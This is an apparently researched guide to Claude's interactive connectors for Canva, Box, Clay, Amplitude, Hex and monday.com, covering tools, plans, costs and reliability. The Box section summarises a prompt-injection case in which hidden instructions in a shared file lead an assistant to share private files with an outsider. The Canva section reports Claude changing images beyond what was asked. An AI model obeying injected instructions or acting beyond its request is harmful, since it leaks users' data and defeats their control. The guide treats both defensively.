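An agency that sends a proposal every week can reuse one design by making a Brand Template, a fixed layout with named fields for details such as the client, price and start date. Claude can then fill in the fields, which Canva calls autofill. In *I Replaced My Design Workflow With Claude + Canva*, a review based on months of use, Ahmed found this far more consistent than generating new designs, because only the content changes.

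Canva's pages are inconsistent about who can use autofill. The October help page restricts it to Canva Enterprise, as does Anthropic's plugin page for creating designs in bulk. A newer Canva page from November, on connecting an AI assistant, includes every plan except Free and Pro Lite. The developer documentation supports the newer page, so Canva has probably opened autofill to more customers without updating every page. Canva also plans to introduce usage limits.

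| Feature | Canva plan |
|---|---|
| Generate designs, edit text and images | All |
| Export | All, but lossless images and transparent backgrounds need Pro or above |
| Brand kits | Pro or above |
| Autofill | Probably Pro or above |
| Resize a design | Pro or above, with a limited trial on Free |

Most of this table comes from Canva's *MCP tools and rate limits*, which uses "Pro and above" to mean the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. Even on the right plan, a user sees only the templates that colleagues have shared with them, and generating designs may use up the monthly AI allowance on their Canva account.

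On a team account, an administrator can block AI assistants altogether. Administrators can also separately turn off Magic Design, the Canva feature that `generate-design` relies on. If it's off for everyone, Claude can still find and edit existing decks but can't generate new ones.

### Are the decks ready for clients?

The harshest review is Online Optimism's *I'd fire Claude if it was a designer*, in which the creative director of a marketing agency tried to get Claude to make a simple Instagram graphic. The first designs didn't use the requested layout or text. Claude then said it could follow exact instructions only in an existing design, so the director had to build a template by hand. Getting one graphic almost right in two sizes took about two hours with Claude, while the director made a full six-slide version in one size in 26 minutes.

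Some of the time went on problems that had little to do with design. Claude couldn't pass a photo from the chat to Canva, so the director uploaded it separately. Several responses failed partway through, and an error stopped all edits to one file. In the last test, Claude replaced two pictures even though the latest prompt was only for new text. It had guessed correctly from an earlier message, but a similar guess in a client's proposal could go unnoticed if nobody checks the preview.

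This was a hard test for the app because the director knew exactly where everything should go. The museum proposal is easier in that respect, since its owner needs a clear argument and a tidy layout and would probably accept any of several designs. Ahmed, who runs a design business, was happy to use Claude and Canva for first drafts and slides "where structure matters more than art direction". Ahmed still adjusted the typography, replaced generic stock photos and checked every export, and concluded that the connector "does not deliver finished client work".

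Canva can apply a brand kit when it generates a design, but in tests by Online Optimism's director, Claude couldn't read exact colours from the kit or apply its fonts during an edit. The director called the kits "virtually useless to Claude", while Ahmed found that colours and fonts appeared reliably without being named in the prompt. Their accounts probably differ because Ahmed was describing newly generated designs and the director was mostly editing an existing one. It therefore makes sense to get the branding right when choosing a candidate. If it's wrong, generating again may be quicker than repairing ten slides.

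Both reviewers found that a logo stored only in the brand kit often doesn't appear, so they also put their logos in Canva's general media library.

Canva has added features since the March test, and newer Claude models may make fewer mistakes, but someone still needs to check a deck before it is "client-ready". Anthropic's Canva plugin can help by comparing a design with the brand kit and marking each aspect as on-brand, off-brand or impossible to verify, though it can't check whether the price on slide 9 is right.

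### How Claude Design overlaps with Canva

On 17 April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Design, its own product for making slides, one-page documents and prototypes of apps and websites. It began as a research preview for the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans. The product now works in every conversation with Claude, and its separate website closes after 14 December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Design*.

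The agency's owner could make the whole museum proposal this way. Syracuse University's *Using Claude Design to Build a PowerPoint Presentation* describes a similar sequence, in which the user reads a first draft, improves it and exports it. But the user can also comment on a slide or edit it directly before exporting, which is closer to what Anthropic promised for Canva in January.

The Canva connector takes a company's branding from its Brand Kit, while Claude Design uses a design system, a company's collected rules and components for how its products look. Claude Design can read this system from code, design files or uploads. Claude then checks its work against the system and corrects it before the user sees it. A large company may already have a design system, but a small agency is more likely to have a logo and a few colours saved in Canva.

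Canva is both a partner in Claude Design and a competitor to it. Claude Design uses Canva's design technology, according to The Next Web's *Canva becomes the design layer inside Claude with new Anthropic partnership*, and users can send finished work to Canva as an editable design that colleagues can work on together. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it intended Claude Design to complement tools like Canva, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic launches Claude Design, and it's trying to work with Canva*.

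The transfer probably relies on HTML, the language of web pages, because Claude Design can export it and Canva launched HTML importing at the same time. Canva's connector also has an import tool that lets Claude mark where each slide begins and include the speaker notes, but it accepts only files at a public web address. Canva forbids Claude from suggesting that users put a private file online to meet this requirement, and allows it only if the user insists after a warning. For a confidential proposal, the owner is better off using Claude Design's option for sending work to Canva, or downloading the PowerPoint file and uploading it to Canva by hand.

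## Box: finding, previewing and questioning files

Box is an online service where companies store files such as contracts, presentations and scanned forms, and control who can open each one. It has more than 120,000 enterprise customers, according to *Challenges in delivering unstructured content efficiently over MCP*, a set of slides by two Box engineers, Cerenza and Krivanka.

Before the interactive apps launched, Claude's Box connector could search files, answer questions about several at once and save new ones, according to Box's *The secure content layer for AI*. The launch let users see the files in the chat, which Box's *First Look* presented as a faster way to pick out the right image, graph or slide deck.

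### Finding the contract

The web agency from the Canva example rents its servers from Northgate Hosting, and the owner wants to know how soon the agency could leave. The owner tells Claude, "Find our contract with Northgate Hosting in Box and show it to me."

Claude calls `search_files_keyword`, which can match file names, descriptions, tags, comments and the text inside files. Claude can narrow the search by folder, file type or date. The search finds only files the owner has permission to open.

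Box's search inside files is limited to about 10,000 characters per document, on Business plans and above (*Searching for Files and Folders*). If Northgate's name is on page 1 and the renewal clause is on page 22, a search for "Northgate" should find the contract, but a search for "automatic renewal" probably won't. One customer, whose reports ran to 15–50 pages, complained that they couldn't find anything past page 3 or 4 (vnallamala, 2026, *Box Search 3.0 Community Roundtable Q&A*). Box replied that its new search engine didn't solve this, but that the company was working on removing the limit.

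Giving Claude words from the file name or the first page helps it find the file. Box normally returns files that match any of the search words, so a search for "Northgate hosting contract" can also return other companies' contracts. Putting an exact phrase in quotation marks narrows the results.

Some companies also label their files with metadata, structured details such as the supplier and the expiry date. Claude has been able to search this metadata with `search_files_metadata` since 12 February 2026, shortly after launch. The owner could ask for every contract that expires before July, if someone has recorded the dates.

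If the owner can find the contract more easily in Box, they can open Claude from there and skip the search. On 8 September 2026, Box began showing an "Ask Claude" button beside file previews by default, unless an administrator had blocked Claude. According to Box's *ChatGPT and Claude moving to Added by Default on September 8*, the button opens Claude with the file's ID and a sample prompt.

### Previewing it in the chat

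Claude opens the contract with `get_file_preview`, and the owner can read it in the conversation. The tool supports PDFs, Word documents, spreadsheets, presentations, emails, many image formats and some design files. Its list of formats, which Composio's *Box MCP* reproduced in August 2026, doesn't include audio, video or plain text files.

The preview can be at most 3 MB. For a PDF, the limit applies to the whole file, so a scanned contract may be too big even if it has only a few pages. For other formats, it applies to the version Box generates for viewing. If the preview is too large, the owner has to open the file in Box.

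As the owner turns the pages, the preview sends Claude the name of the open file and the current page number. The owner can then ask "What does this clause mean?" without giving a page number. To see the page, Claude has to get a picture of it with a second tool, `get_preview_page`. Box's *Available tools* list, which dates from November, doesn't include that tool, so if Claude doesn't seem to know which page is open, it's best to quote the clause.

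Box's documentation describes the preview as a way to view files, with no editing controls. According to the launch post, search results would also have a visual display, but the tool descriptions mention an interface only for the preview, so a list of matching files probably appears as text. Anthropic's directory page for the connector, *Box*, leaves out the preview tool, but Box's own list includes it as on by default.

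### Does Claude or Box AI answer?

The owner now asks, "When does it renew, and how much notice do we have to give?" The contract renews on 1 June 2027 unless either company gives 90 days' written notice. Claude can read the contract itself or pass the question to Box AI, Box's own set of AI features:

| Method | Tool | What Claude receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reads the text | `get_file_content` | The text of the contract |
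| Claude looks at the open page | `get_preview_page` | A picture of one page |
| Box AI reads the contract | `ai_qa_single_file` | An answer, with the passages it relied on when available |

In its tool descriptions, Box tells Claude to prefer reading the text of a single file because this is faster and more efficient. Claude still chooses the method, so the owner can request one by adding "read the contract yourself" or "use Box AI" to the prompt.

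Having Claude read the contract itself is probably the better choice here. With the text in the conversation, Claude can check how the contract defines "written notice" and work out that 3 March 2027 is 90 days before the renewal. If Box AI answers instead and misses an exception in another clause, Claude has only the answer and a few passages to work from. Box also warns that Box AI gives mixed and sometimes inaccurate results on numbers, calculations and tables, which is a significant weakness for a question about dates and notice periods.

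To provide a file's text, Box converts the file to Markdown if it can, or to plain text if it can't. Box's *Overcoming your MCP file, security, and access challenges* describes such conversions as "lossy". If the notice periods are in a complicated table, it's worth opening that page in the preview and asking Claude to look at the picture.

Box AI is better for citations because its answers can include the relevant passage and the name of the source file, whereas `get_file_content` returns only text. With `get_file_content`, the owner can still check an answer by asking Claude to quote the sentence that sets the notice period, then finding it in the preview. Box AI doesn't take page numbers into account, so any page reference it gives needs checking.

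Neither method helps if Claude has the wrong document. If Northgate changed the notice period to 120 days in a separate amendment, even a perfect reading of the original contract gives the wrong deadline. The owner should ask Claude to look for amendments too, and can then use `ai_qa_multi_file` to compare them with the contract.

No accuracy figures or independent tests of Box inside Claude appear to be available. Before relying on it, a company could try it on ten contracts whose renewal dates and notice periods the company already knows.

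### Where the contract's text goes

Box states that "No files are permanently shared with the AI platform," but when Claude reads the contract, the document's text goes to Anthropic and becomes part of the conversation.

If Box AI answers the question, Claude gets much less of the contract, but another AI company's model may process the document. Box sends each question to a default model, and its developer guide includes settings for models from OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service. PromptArmor drew attention to this kind of arrangement in its review of Claude's connectors.

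A company that has approved Box AI for its contracts but doesn't want to send them to Anthropic could block `get_file_content` and the preview tools. Anthropic would still receive Box AI's answers and any passages quoted in them.

### Long contracts, scans and large batches

Claude can read the text of files up to 50 MB. Box AI's limit applies to the extracted text, and is 1 MB on some Box pages and 2 MB on others. The difference rarely matters for a contract. A Box employee replying to Kyle_Domsohn (2024) in *AI for Box Hubs index limit* compared the earlier 1 MB limit to 500 pages of a PDF. But Box AI usually ignores text beyond the limit without showing an error message, so it could miss a schedule at the end of a very long set of documents.

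Scanned contracts are harder to search because Box's search doesn't use optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into searchable text. Claude can find a scan by its name or labels, but not by its wording unless the file already contains a text layer. `get_file_content` returns an error if Box has no text for the file.

The owner can get around this by opening the scan in the preview and having Claude look at the relevant page. Claude can also use one of Box AI's extraction tools, which fill in named fields such as "renewal date" and "notice period". Box's developer guide lists automatic OCR for structured extraction from PDFs and common image formats, but also a general limit of five images or pages per request, so a clause on page 22 of a scan may be out of reach.

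Before the launch, Box had suggested that legal teams could review "entire contract portfolios" with a single query, but its developer guide limits a question about multiple files to 25. For a larger collection, the agency could put its contracts in a Box Hub, which holds up to 20,000 files on one subject, and ask Box AI about the whole Hub. Asking about the Hub works for finding contracts with unusual terms, but extraction is better for a table of every renewal date because it looks for the same details in each file.

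### Box plans and administrator settings

The connector works on every Box plan, and ordinary use through Claude costs nothing extra. Box AI's tools require a plan that includes Box AI, and they use AI Units, Box's measure of paid AI use. Box includes units in its Enterprise plans, but Business and Business Plus customers have to buy them.

It isn't clear what happens in Claude when the AI Units run out. Box lists its question-answering service for developers as blocked when they do, but lists "MCP Partner Apps", which may include Claude, as still available. Claude's own reading of files doesn't use AI Units, so users could fall back on that.

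A Box administrator also has to enable the service behind the AI tools, and can turn off any tool, which normally hides it from Claude. If Claude can find the contract but can't ask Box AI about it, the administrator's settings may be the reason.

Another possible cause is that Northgate owns the file. Within Box, Box AI often can't read a document shared by an outside company that hasn't enabled Box AI, and the same restriction may apply when users ask about the file through Claude. Box suggests copying the file into the user's own account or asking the other company's administrator to enable Box AI.

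### Uploading, editing, moving and sharing

At launch, Anthropic did not promise that users could change files in Box. Before the launch, it had listed the connector's permission as "Read", although Box's server could already upload files. The current directory page says users can "Search, edit and get insights".

Box's release notes and its November tool list give this history:

| Action | Available since | Default setting in November 2026 |
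|---|---|---|
| Upload a new file or create a folder | September 2025 | On |
| Upload a new version of a file | September 2025 | Off |
| Comment on a file | November 2025 | On |
| Rename a file | November 2025 | Off |
| Copy a file | After launch | On |
| Move a file | After launch | Off |
| Edit an Office file or PDF and save it back | After launch | Off |
| Create a shared link or invite a collaborator | After launch | Off |

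All of these are direct tools, so Claude's approval prompt is the user's main check. The list has no tool for deleting files.

The owner could ask Claude to write a letter ending the contract and save it beside the original. The basic upload tool takes text, so the letter may lack the agency's formatting. To include that formatting, the agency could use Box Doc Gen, which fills in a Word or PowerPoint template. Box added Doc Gen to its MCP server on 12 February 2026, but an administrator now has to turn on the tool that generates the documents.

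Editing an existing Word file is harder because the file contains much more than its text. Sending the whole file through the AI model as a long string of characters is slow, and the model can damage the file. Box's *Upload and download binary with MCP* tested this older method in Claude's desktop app, and it corrupted a 175 KB file and failed completely at 20 MB. Box's newer method gives Claude a temporary link, so the file can move between Box and the place where Claude runs code without passing through the model. The transfer took about 30 seconds in Box's test, which checked whether the file arrived intact but not whether Claude had edited it well.

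A Box administrator must turn on the two tools that create these links. Box's *Upload and download PDFs PowerPoint Word and Excel files* explains that the owner of the company's Claude account must also add Box's transfer addresses to Claude's list of permitted sites.

Sharing carries the greatest risk, because it can give outsiders access to a confidential file. In Box's example of prompt injection, Bob shares a harmless document with Alice and later adds hidden instructions to it. When Alice asks her AI assistant for a financial projection, it finds the document and shares her private files with Bob. Box treats any tool that changes something, even one that renames a folder, as a possible way to leak data. The agency's contracts come from other companies, so it makes sense to leave the sharing tools off and send links from Box itself.

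## Clay: researching companies and drafting outreach

Sales prospecting means finding companies that might buy something, working out who to contact at each one, and contacting them. Clay is an online service that does much of the research. It buys data from outside providers, some of which specialise in email addresses, company funding or the software a company uses. The user starts with only a name and Clay adds the details, which salespeople call enrichment.

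At launch, Anthropic promised users help with drafting messages in Clay but not with sending them, which still requires another service or extra setup. Clay (2026) argued in its launch post that salespeople using Claude had previously been limited to the public web. The app probably helps most with contact details, which companies rarely publish. Funding news is often free online, and Claude can search for it without Clay.

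### Finding companies and people

Suppose the web agency from the Canva and Box examples needs new clients. The owner thinks software companies that have just raised money are the likeliest to pay for a better website. The research goes in this order, using tools from the directory page, Anthropic's *Clay*:

| Step | Tool | What Clay provides | What Claude does | Costs credits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
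| Find a type of company | Not on Anthropic's list | Matching companies with basic details | Turns the request into search filters | No |
| Research one company | `find-and-enrich-company` | Size, funding, hiring and software used | Summarises the findings | Yes, for enrichments |
| Find people in a role | `find-and-enrich-contacts-at-company` | Names, job titles, locations and LinkedIn pages | Chooses which job titles to look for | No |
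| Get contact details | `add-contact-data-points` | Email addresses and phone numbers | Requests them | Yes |
| Draft a message | None | Facts to mention | Writes the message | Only for new facts |

The owner types, "Find software companies in Boston with 50 to 200 employees." The results appear as a table in the chat, 20 at a time. According to Clay's documentation, the user can filter the table, add more details about the people in it, and load more pages, up to 100 results in total. Clay's product page advertises up to 1,000, so the documentation may be out of date. Clay (2026) recommends the chat for only 1 to 20 contacts and its own website for anything larger.

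The owner picks one company, Larkfield (an invented name), and asks about its size and funding. Including the company's web address helps, since several companies may share a name. In a demonstration of this step, Clay returned recent product launches, hiring trends and a table of the company's priorities, with sources. The headcount and funding figures come from data providers, but the priorities are an AI model's interpretation. Clay runs its own AI research agents, so Claude may be summarising text that another model wrote.

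Next the owner asks, "Who runs marketing at Larkfield?" Claude has to translate that into a search. In the format from Clay's server documentation, it might look like this:

```
companyIdentifier: "larkfield.example"
contactFilters: {
  job_title_keywords: ["Head of Marketing", "VP Marketing", "CMO"],
  locations: ["Boston"]
}
```

This search could miss the person in charge if their title is "Director of Growth". The location filter could also exclude someone who works from another city. If the table is empty, it's worth asking Claude which filters it used before concluding that Larkfield has no marketing team.

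That format ties each search to one company, and Clay's launch prompts also started with a named company. Clay has offered Advanced Search by default in Claude since about the start of September 2026. Clay's *Product Roundup Week of August 31, 2026* (2026) describes it as searching companies, people and jobs together. The owner could now ask for heads of marketing at Boston software companies that are hiring web designers, which would previously have taken several searches. Users who don't see the new tools may need to reconnect Clay.

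These results stay in the conversation unless the user clicks "Open in Clay", which saves them as a table in the user's Clay account.

### How reliable are the contact details?

The search finds Maya Ortiz, Larkfield's head of marketing, and the owner asks for an email address and phone number. For details like these, Clay often uses a waterfall, which tries several data providers in turn:

1. Clay asks the first provider for Ortiz's email address.
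2. If the provider returns one, Clay checks whether it is valid.
3. If the address fails the check, or the provider has none, Clay asks the next provider.
4. Clay stops at the first address that passes, or when it runs out of providers.

This should find more addresses than any single provider would. Clay also advertises on its product page that it validates every email address and phone number. But an email check usually tests whether an address can receive mail, not whether Ortiz still reads it. Some companies also accept mail sent to any address at their domain, even one that doesn't exist, so the check can't tell a real address there from a guess.

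People change jobs, so contact data goes out of date quickly. Clay fetches enrichment data from the provider when the user requests it, but a record fetched today may still list the job a person had last year. Clay also lets users reuse saved results instead of paying for them again, which saves money but makes it easier to rely on old data by accident.

Clay's documentation for Claude includes no error rate. Its pricing example assumes that Clay finds emails for 90 of 100 people, but doesn't include how many of those emails are correct. According to Clay's course, Claude can rate its own confidence in the results, but that rating is also generated by the model and doesn't replace checking. Before writing, the owner can take a minute to look for Ortiz on Larkfield's website or LinkedIn, which catches the most embarrassing mistakes.

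### What 20 contacts cost

Searching for people and companies is free, but enrichment costs credits. On 11 March 2026, Clay split its old credits into Data Credits, which pay for data, and Actions, which pay for work on Clay's platform. *Introducing Clay's new pricing* (Anand and Parekh, 2026) lists Data Credits at $0.05 or less each and Actions at under a cent each, and announces cuts of 50–90% in the price of Clay's data.

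Clay's *Actions & Data Credits* gives a price of 0.5 Data Credits for a LinkedIn profile and 0.5 for an email address. If the owner wants both for 20 heads of marketing, and Clay finds 90% of the emails, the sum is:

| Item | Calculation | Data Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Find 20 people | Free | 0 |
| Get their LinkedIn profiles | 20 × 0.5 | 10 |
| Get their email addresses | 18 × 0.5 | 9 |
| Total | | 19 |

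At $0.05 per credit, that comes to $0.95, plus a few dozen Actions. Clay gives everyone 500 free credits when they first connect it to Claude, so the agency could do this many times before paying.

The cost rises quickly with more detail. Clay estimates 6–20 Data Credits for a fully enriched record, or 120–400 credits ($6–$20) for the same 20 people. Clay's page *How does pricing work?* estimates 20–100 credits for each request through an AI assistant, but it is undated and may use the prices from before March.

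Phone numbers cost more, although Clay's current guides don't list a price. An older Clay page listed 2–25 credits for a mobile number, depending on the provider. At 25 credits each, 20 numbers would have used up the free allowance of 500 credits. Under the March plans, phone enrichment starts with the Launch plan, at $185 a month. It isn't clear whether free-plan users can spend their credits on phone numbers in Claude, so it's best to try one before planning a calling campaign.

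Clay doesn't charge when a search finds nothing, but customers can still pay for an address that fails its check. Clay's *Do unsuccessful searches consume Data Credits?* explains that each provider in a waterfall gets paid if it returns data, even if the check then rejects that data. If the provider later refunds Clay for bad data, Clay refunds the customer.

The hardest costs to predict come from Claude's own choices, because one question can lead it to run a search, enrich everyone it finds and then start another process, each with its own charge. Starting with "Tell me everything about these 20 people" is therefore expensive. The owner can ask for names first, enrich only the promising ones, and have Claude check the balance before and after with `get-credits-available`.

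Clay added spending limits for each user in March, as part of the second version of the connector. It suggests a limit of 500 credits a month for a salesperson who uses it lightly, and warns that teams with no limits can spend three months' credits in a week. Someone who reaches the limit can't run more enrichments until the first of the next month, unless an administrator raises it. Limits became more important in September, when Clay introduced automatic top-ups, which charge the company's card if credits run low.

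### Who writes the message?

The owner now asks Claude, "Draft a short email to Maya Ortiz about redesigning Larkfield's website." None of the seven tools on Anthropic's list writes emails, so Claude almost certainly writes this one, using facts from Clay and whatever else is in the conversation. The result might be:

> **Subject:** Your new careers page
>
> Hi Maya,
>
> Congratulations on the $12 million round in September. With 14 jobs open, your team must be under pressure to finish the new careers page.
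>
> We recently helped another Boston software company double its job applications. Do you have 20 minutes next week to talk?

This reads well, but half of it may be untrue:

| Detail | Likely source | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million in September | Clay's funding data | Check Larkfield's announcement |
| 14 open jobs | Clay's hiring data | Check that the jobs are still open |
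| A new careers page and pressure to finish it | Claude's guess, based on the hiring | Delete it |
| A client that doubled its applications | Invented, unless the owner supplied it | Replace it with a real client and result |

The guess about the careers page is the riskiest line because it sounds like research. Personal details carry the same risk. If Clay has matched Ortiz to somebody else's profile, Claude may congratulate Ortiz on a talk that the other person gave. People write their own profiles, so a profile could also contain a prompt injection.

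These errors are easier to find if the user asks Claude to add a list below the draft giving the source of every factual claim. A good prompt would also include the agency's real experience and tell Claude not to guess at Larkfield's problems.

Clay's advice on AI writing is somewhat inconsistent. The demonstration in its course for salespeople produces two complete emails and an explanation of how they avoided overclaiming. But Clay's *Intro to AI Snippets (Copywriting)* recommends having AI write only single sentences or short phrases within a message, for better control and accuracy. The second approach suits cold emails better. The owner could write one honest description of the agency and have Claude add only an opening sentence about each company, which leaves one sentence to check per person.

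### Getting the message out of the chat

The owner can copy the draft into an email program, which works on any plan. The other ways of sending need something besides the basic Clay connector:

| Route | What it needs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste | Nothing | The owner sends the email |
| Gmail or another connected email service | A second connector in Claude | Claude passes the message to that service |
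| Sequencer | A Function that somebody has set up in Clay | Clay adds the person to an email campaign |

Clay describes sending emails "straight from Gmail", but Claude can do this only if the Gmail connector has a tool for sending and the user's approval settings allow it. If the connector can only save drafts, the user has to open Gmail and press "Send".

A sequencer is a program that sends a series of emails, often with automatic follow-ups if the person doesn't reply. Claude can use one through Clay only if a company first builds a Function, a reusable process that runs in Clay. Functions can also score potential customers, write emails or look up customer records in Salesforce. They became available in Claude with the March update, which Clay's *Product Roundup Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) presents as the step from simple lookups to processes that a company designs for its salespeople.

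Approving a Function deserves more care than approving a search. Clay's *MCP troubleshooting and FAQs* lists one tool, `run_subroutine_no_mapping`, for running custom Functions. If Claude uses that tool for every Function, one "Always allow" setting would cover both a harmless company lookup and a Function that starts a series of emails. It's safer to leave the tool on "Needs approval" and read the Function's name each time.

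### The law on unsolicited sales email

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act lets a business email someone without asking first. It covers messages to other businesses and applies to single sales emails as well as mass mailings. The sender must use an accurate name and subject line, make clear that the message is an advertisement, include a postal address, explain how to opt out, and honour an opt-out within ten business days. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per email.

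The draft to Ortiz would probably break several of these rules. It has no postal address, opt-out or notice that it's an advertisement, and its subject line mentions a careers page that may not exist. Claude can add the missing parts if the owner asks.

European rules are stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a work address that identifies Ortiz is personal data even though it belongs to an employer. The GDPR applies to an agency in the European Union wherever its contacts live, and it can apply to an agency elsewhere that offers services to people in the EU. The agency needs a legal basis for using the data. Many companies rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their reasons for using it against the person's rights. If Ortiz objects to marketing, the agency has to stop.

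The agency also has to tell Ortiz where it got the data, no later than the first message. This is awkward with a waterfall, because the address could have come from any of several providers. The owner should find out which provider supplied it before sending the email, and choose another contact if they can't find out from Claude or Clay.

A legal basis under the GDPR doesn't always make the email lawful, because separate national rules cover electronic marketing. Germany generally requires consent before a marketing email, even to a business. France lets companies email people about matters related to their jobs, provided the recipients can refuse. Emailing 20 marketing heads across Europe could therefore require several approaches, and nothing in Clay's guides for Claude suggests that the app sorts contacts by these national rules.

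### Clay's answer on data and compliance

Clay's *MCP Security & Privacy* states that Clay complies with the GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act, encrypts data, and vets and monitors its data providers. In Claude, Clay uses only some of its more than 200 providers, though a company can add others through a Function.

Those commitments cover how Clay handles data, not whether a customer may email a particular person. Clay describes itself as a data processor, which under the GDPR means a company that handles data on someone else's instructions. That leaves the customer, who gives the instructions, with most of the responsibility for a sales campaign. Clay's list of customer duties covers who can connect, which Functions they can use, and which AI accounts the company has approved, but not consent, opt-outs or telling people where their data came from.

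Clay also tells customers that Anthropic doesn't train AI models on their data by default. This refers to Anthropic's commercial customers, but Clay's connector also works with free Claude accounts. A user on a personal plan should check the training setting in Claude before adding other people's phone numbers to a conversation.

Opt-outs need the most attention. If Ortiz asks the agency to stop writing, a later search can still return the same name and address, because the request doesn't delete the record held by Clay's data providers. The agency has to keep its own do-not-contact list and have Claude check every new batch against it, or build the check into the Function that sends the emails.

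## Amplitude, Hex and monday.com: charts, data questions and project boards

Amplitude, Hex and monday.com let users ask questions about a company's records. Amplitude tracks what people do on a website or in an app. Hex is a shared workspace where teams analyse data from company databases, and monday.com is a tool for managing projects on boards. All three can show a chart or table in the conversation, but they differ in where the numbers come from and how much the user can change.

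### Amplitude: a chart of sign-ups

Suppose the City Museum from the Canva example now has its new website, where visitors create an account to buy tickets. Amplitude records each step a visitor takes as an event, such as "Opened sign-up form" or "Created account", with details such as device type. The museum's web manager asks Claude, "Show me how many people have created an account each week since September."

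Claude first has to find out which event the museum uses for a new account. Anthropic's *Amplitude*, the connector's directory page, lists 24 tools. Judging by their names, Claude can look up the event with `search_amp_data_taxonomy`, get the numbers with `query_amplitude_data` and draw the chart with `render_amplitude_chart`. The manager doesn't need to know SQL, the standard language for database queries.

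Suppose a manager has a chart in Claude that shows 120 new accounts last week. The manager changes the date range to the past seven days, then switches the user group from everyone to people on phones, and the chart redraws each time without another prompt. Anthropic said users could "adjust parameters interactively", which should work this way. But neither the announcement nor the directory page names the parameters, so the chart may not have both controls. If one is missing, the manager can type a request instead, such as "the same chart, but only for people on phones".

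Comparing the two groups could reveal something like this (the figures are invented):

| Past seven days | Phones | Computers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the sign-up form | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Created an account | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Share who finished | 12% | 60% | 30% |

The form barely works on phones, but the overall rate of 30% doesn't show this. The directory page also lists tools for session replays, which are recordings of individual visits, so the manager could next ask Claude where phone users gave up.

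Amplitude requires a separate permission to create or change anything. Someone without it can still ask for charts but can't have Claude save one in Amplitude. The permission also covers changes to experiments, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different visitors. If the museum only wants charts, it is safer to leave the permission off.

### Hex: a question about shop sales

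The museum's shop keeps its orders in a database connected to Hex. The shop manager asks Claude, "What were our best-selling products last quarter?" Hex uses almost the same question in its documentation, with these steps:

1. Claude sends the question to Hex with `create_thread`. This starts a Thread, which is a conversation with Hex's own AI agent.
2. Hex's agent chooses among the databases the manager can access, writes a query and runs it.
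3. Claude keeps checking on the Thread with `get_thread`, while a panel in the chat shows the agent's steps.
4. When the agent finishes, its charts and tables appear as a row of cards. Claude summarises the findings and links to the Thread in Hex.

Claude passes the question to Hex's agent, the agent writes and runs the query, and Claude reports the answer. Either can make a mistake. Claude might change the question's meaning when rewording it, or misstate a figure in its summary. If the summary and the chart disagree, the chart is the more reliable record of what the agent found.

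Hex warns that a Thread typically takes several minutes. The manager can then ask, "Can you break that down by sales channel?", and Claude continues the same Thread. Hex rejects follow-ups sent while the first question is still running, and Claude can't continue a Thread that someone started in Hex.

Claude can sometimes write the query instead. Hex's documentation now includes 13 tools for creating, editing and running notebooks, which are documents that combine queries, code and text. These tools require the Editor role in Hex. Claude's changes go straight into the draft that colleagues open, but they don't alter any published version. Anthropic's directory page for the connector, *Hex*, lists only four tools, for searching projects and running Threads, so the notebook tools may not be available to everyone in Claude.

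### What Hex's "citations" let the user check

Anthropic promised that Hex's answers would come with "interactive charts, tables, and citations". Hex's launch post doesn't use the word "citations". It explains that users can click on the agent's steps to see which tables it used and read the SQL, which is probably what Anthropic meant. They can also see whether the agent used a semantic model, a company's shared definitions of terms such as "revenue". For the shop manager's question, the SQL might look like this (the notes after the double dashes are explanations):

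```
SELECT product, SUM(quantity) AS sold   -- add up the units of each product
FROM shop_orders                        -- in the table of shop orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01'
  AND order_date < '2026-10-01'         -- July to September only
  AND status <> 'refunded'              -- leave out refunded orders
GROUP BY product
ORDER BY sold DESC                      -- biggest seller first
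LIMIT 5                                 -- show the top five
```

The SQL query is more useful than a link to a source document because it shows exactly what the agent counted. But it helps only people who can read SQL or know someone who can. Others can ask Claude to explain the query line by line and check whether the explanation matches what they meant.

Hex's charts are less adjustable than the ones Amplitude promises. Users can hover over a chart to see exact values, and they can copy the data into a spreadsheet or slide. Hex doesn't mention controls for the dates or filters, so changing them probably takes a follow-up question and another wait.

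The panels and charts in Claude expire after 24 hours, but the Thread remains in Hex, so anyone who needs a chart for longer can keep the link.

The connector is still in beta and requires a Hex Team or Enterprise plan and at least the Explorer role. Users can't pass a file, such as a sales spreadsheet, from the conversation to Hex. If administrators mark a database as sensitive, Claude can't query it through Hex unless they specifically allow it, so an answer in Claude may lack data that the same person could use in Hex. Switching off Hex's API access doesn't switch off access from Claude.

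### monday.com: updating a board and assigning work

On a monday.com board, each row is an item, usually a task, with columns for details such as its status, owner and dates. Claude can create new boards, much as it creates projects in Asana. Suppose, though, that the web agency already has a board for the remaining work on the museum's website.

*From Prompts to Clicks*, an article by Lavi, a technical lead at monday.com, describes what should happen when the owner asks, "How's the museum project doing?" A "battery" appears, which is a bar with a coloured segment for each status. In Lavi's sample data, 12 items are done, 5 are in progress and 3 are stuck. Clicking "Stuck" opens a table of those three items, and clicking one of them shows its details. The table also sends the selected item to the AI assistant, so the owner can refer to it as "this item" in the next request.

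To update the board, the owner types, "Mark the ticket page as done and add a comment that it passed the phone test." Claude can change the status with `change_item_column_values` and add the comment with `create_update` (monday.com calls comments "updates"). Both are direct tools, so the owner won't see a draft first.

The table should then refresh by itself. According to *Show Table (Platform MCP UI)* in monday.com's developer documentation, this happens after "any update to an item". However, the instruction for AI models covers only "adding an update", which may just mean adding a comment. If the table still shows the old status, the owner can ask Claude to show the board again.

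monday.com has a panel for previewing task assignments. When the owner asks, "Show me the smart assign UI for all unassigned items on the museum board," Claude looks up the people in the account and suggests someone for each task. According to *Show Assign (Platform MCP UI)*, the panel then lists the tasks beside the suggested people, with job titles where available, so the user can review and confirm the assignments. The sample suggestions assign a design task to a product designer and a login bug to a frontend engineer.

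A job title doesn't show whether somebody has time for the work. Lavi describes an assistant that also used Gmail and Calendar to find out who was free, but this requires the user to connect those services and have access to colleagues' calendars. Checking the board after confirming is also worthwhile because of the reported limits on what an app's buttons can change from inside Claude. If the owner names a person, as in "Give the ticket page to Sam", Claude can reassign the work directly without the panel.

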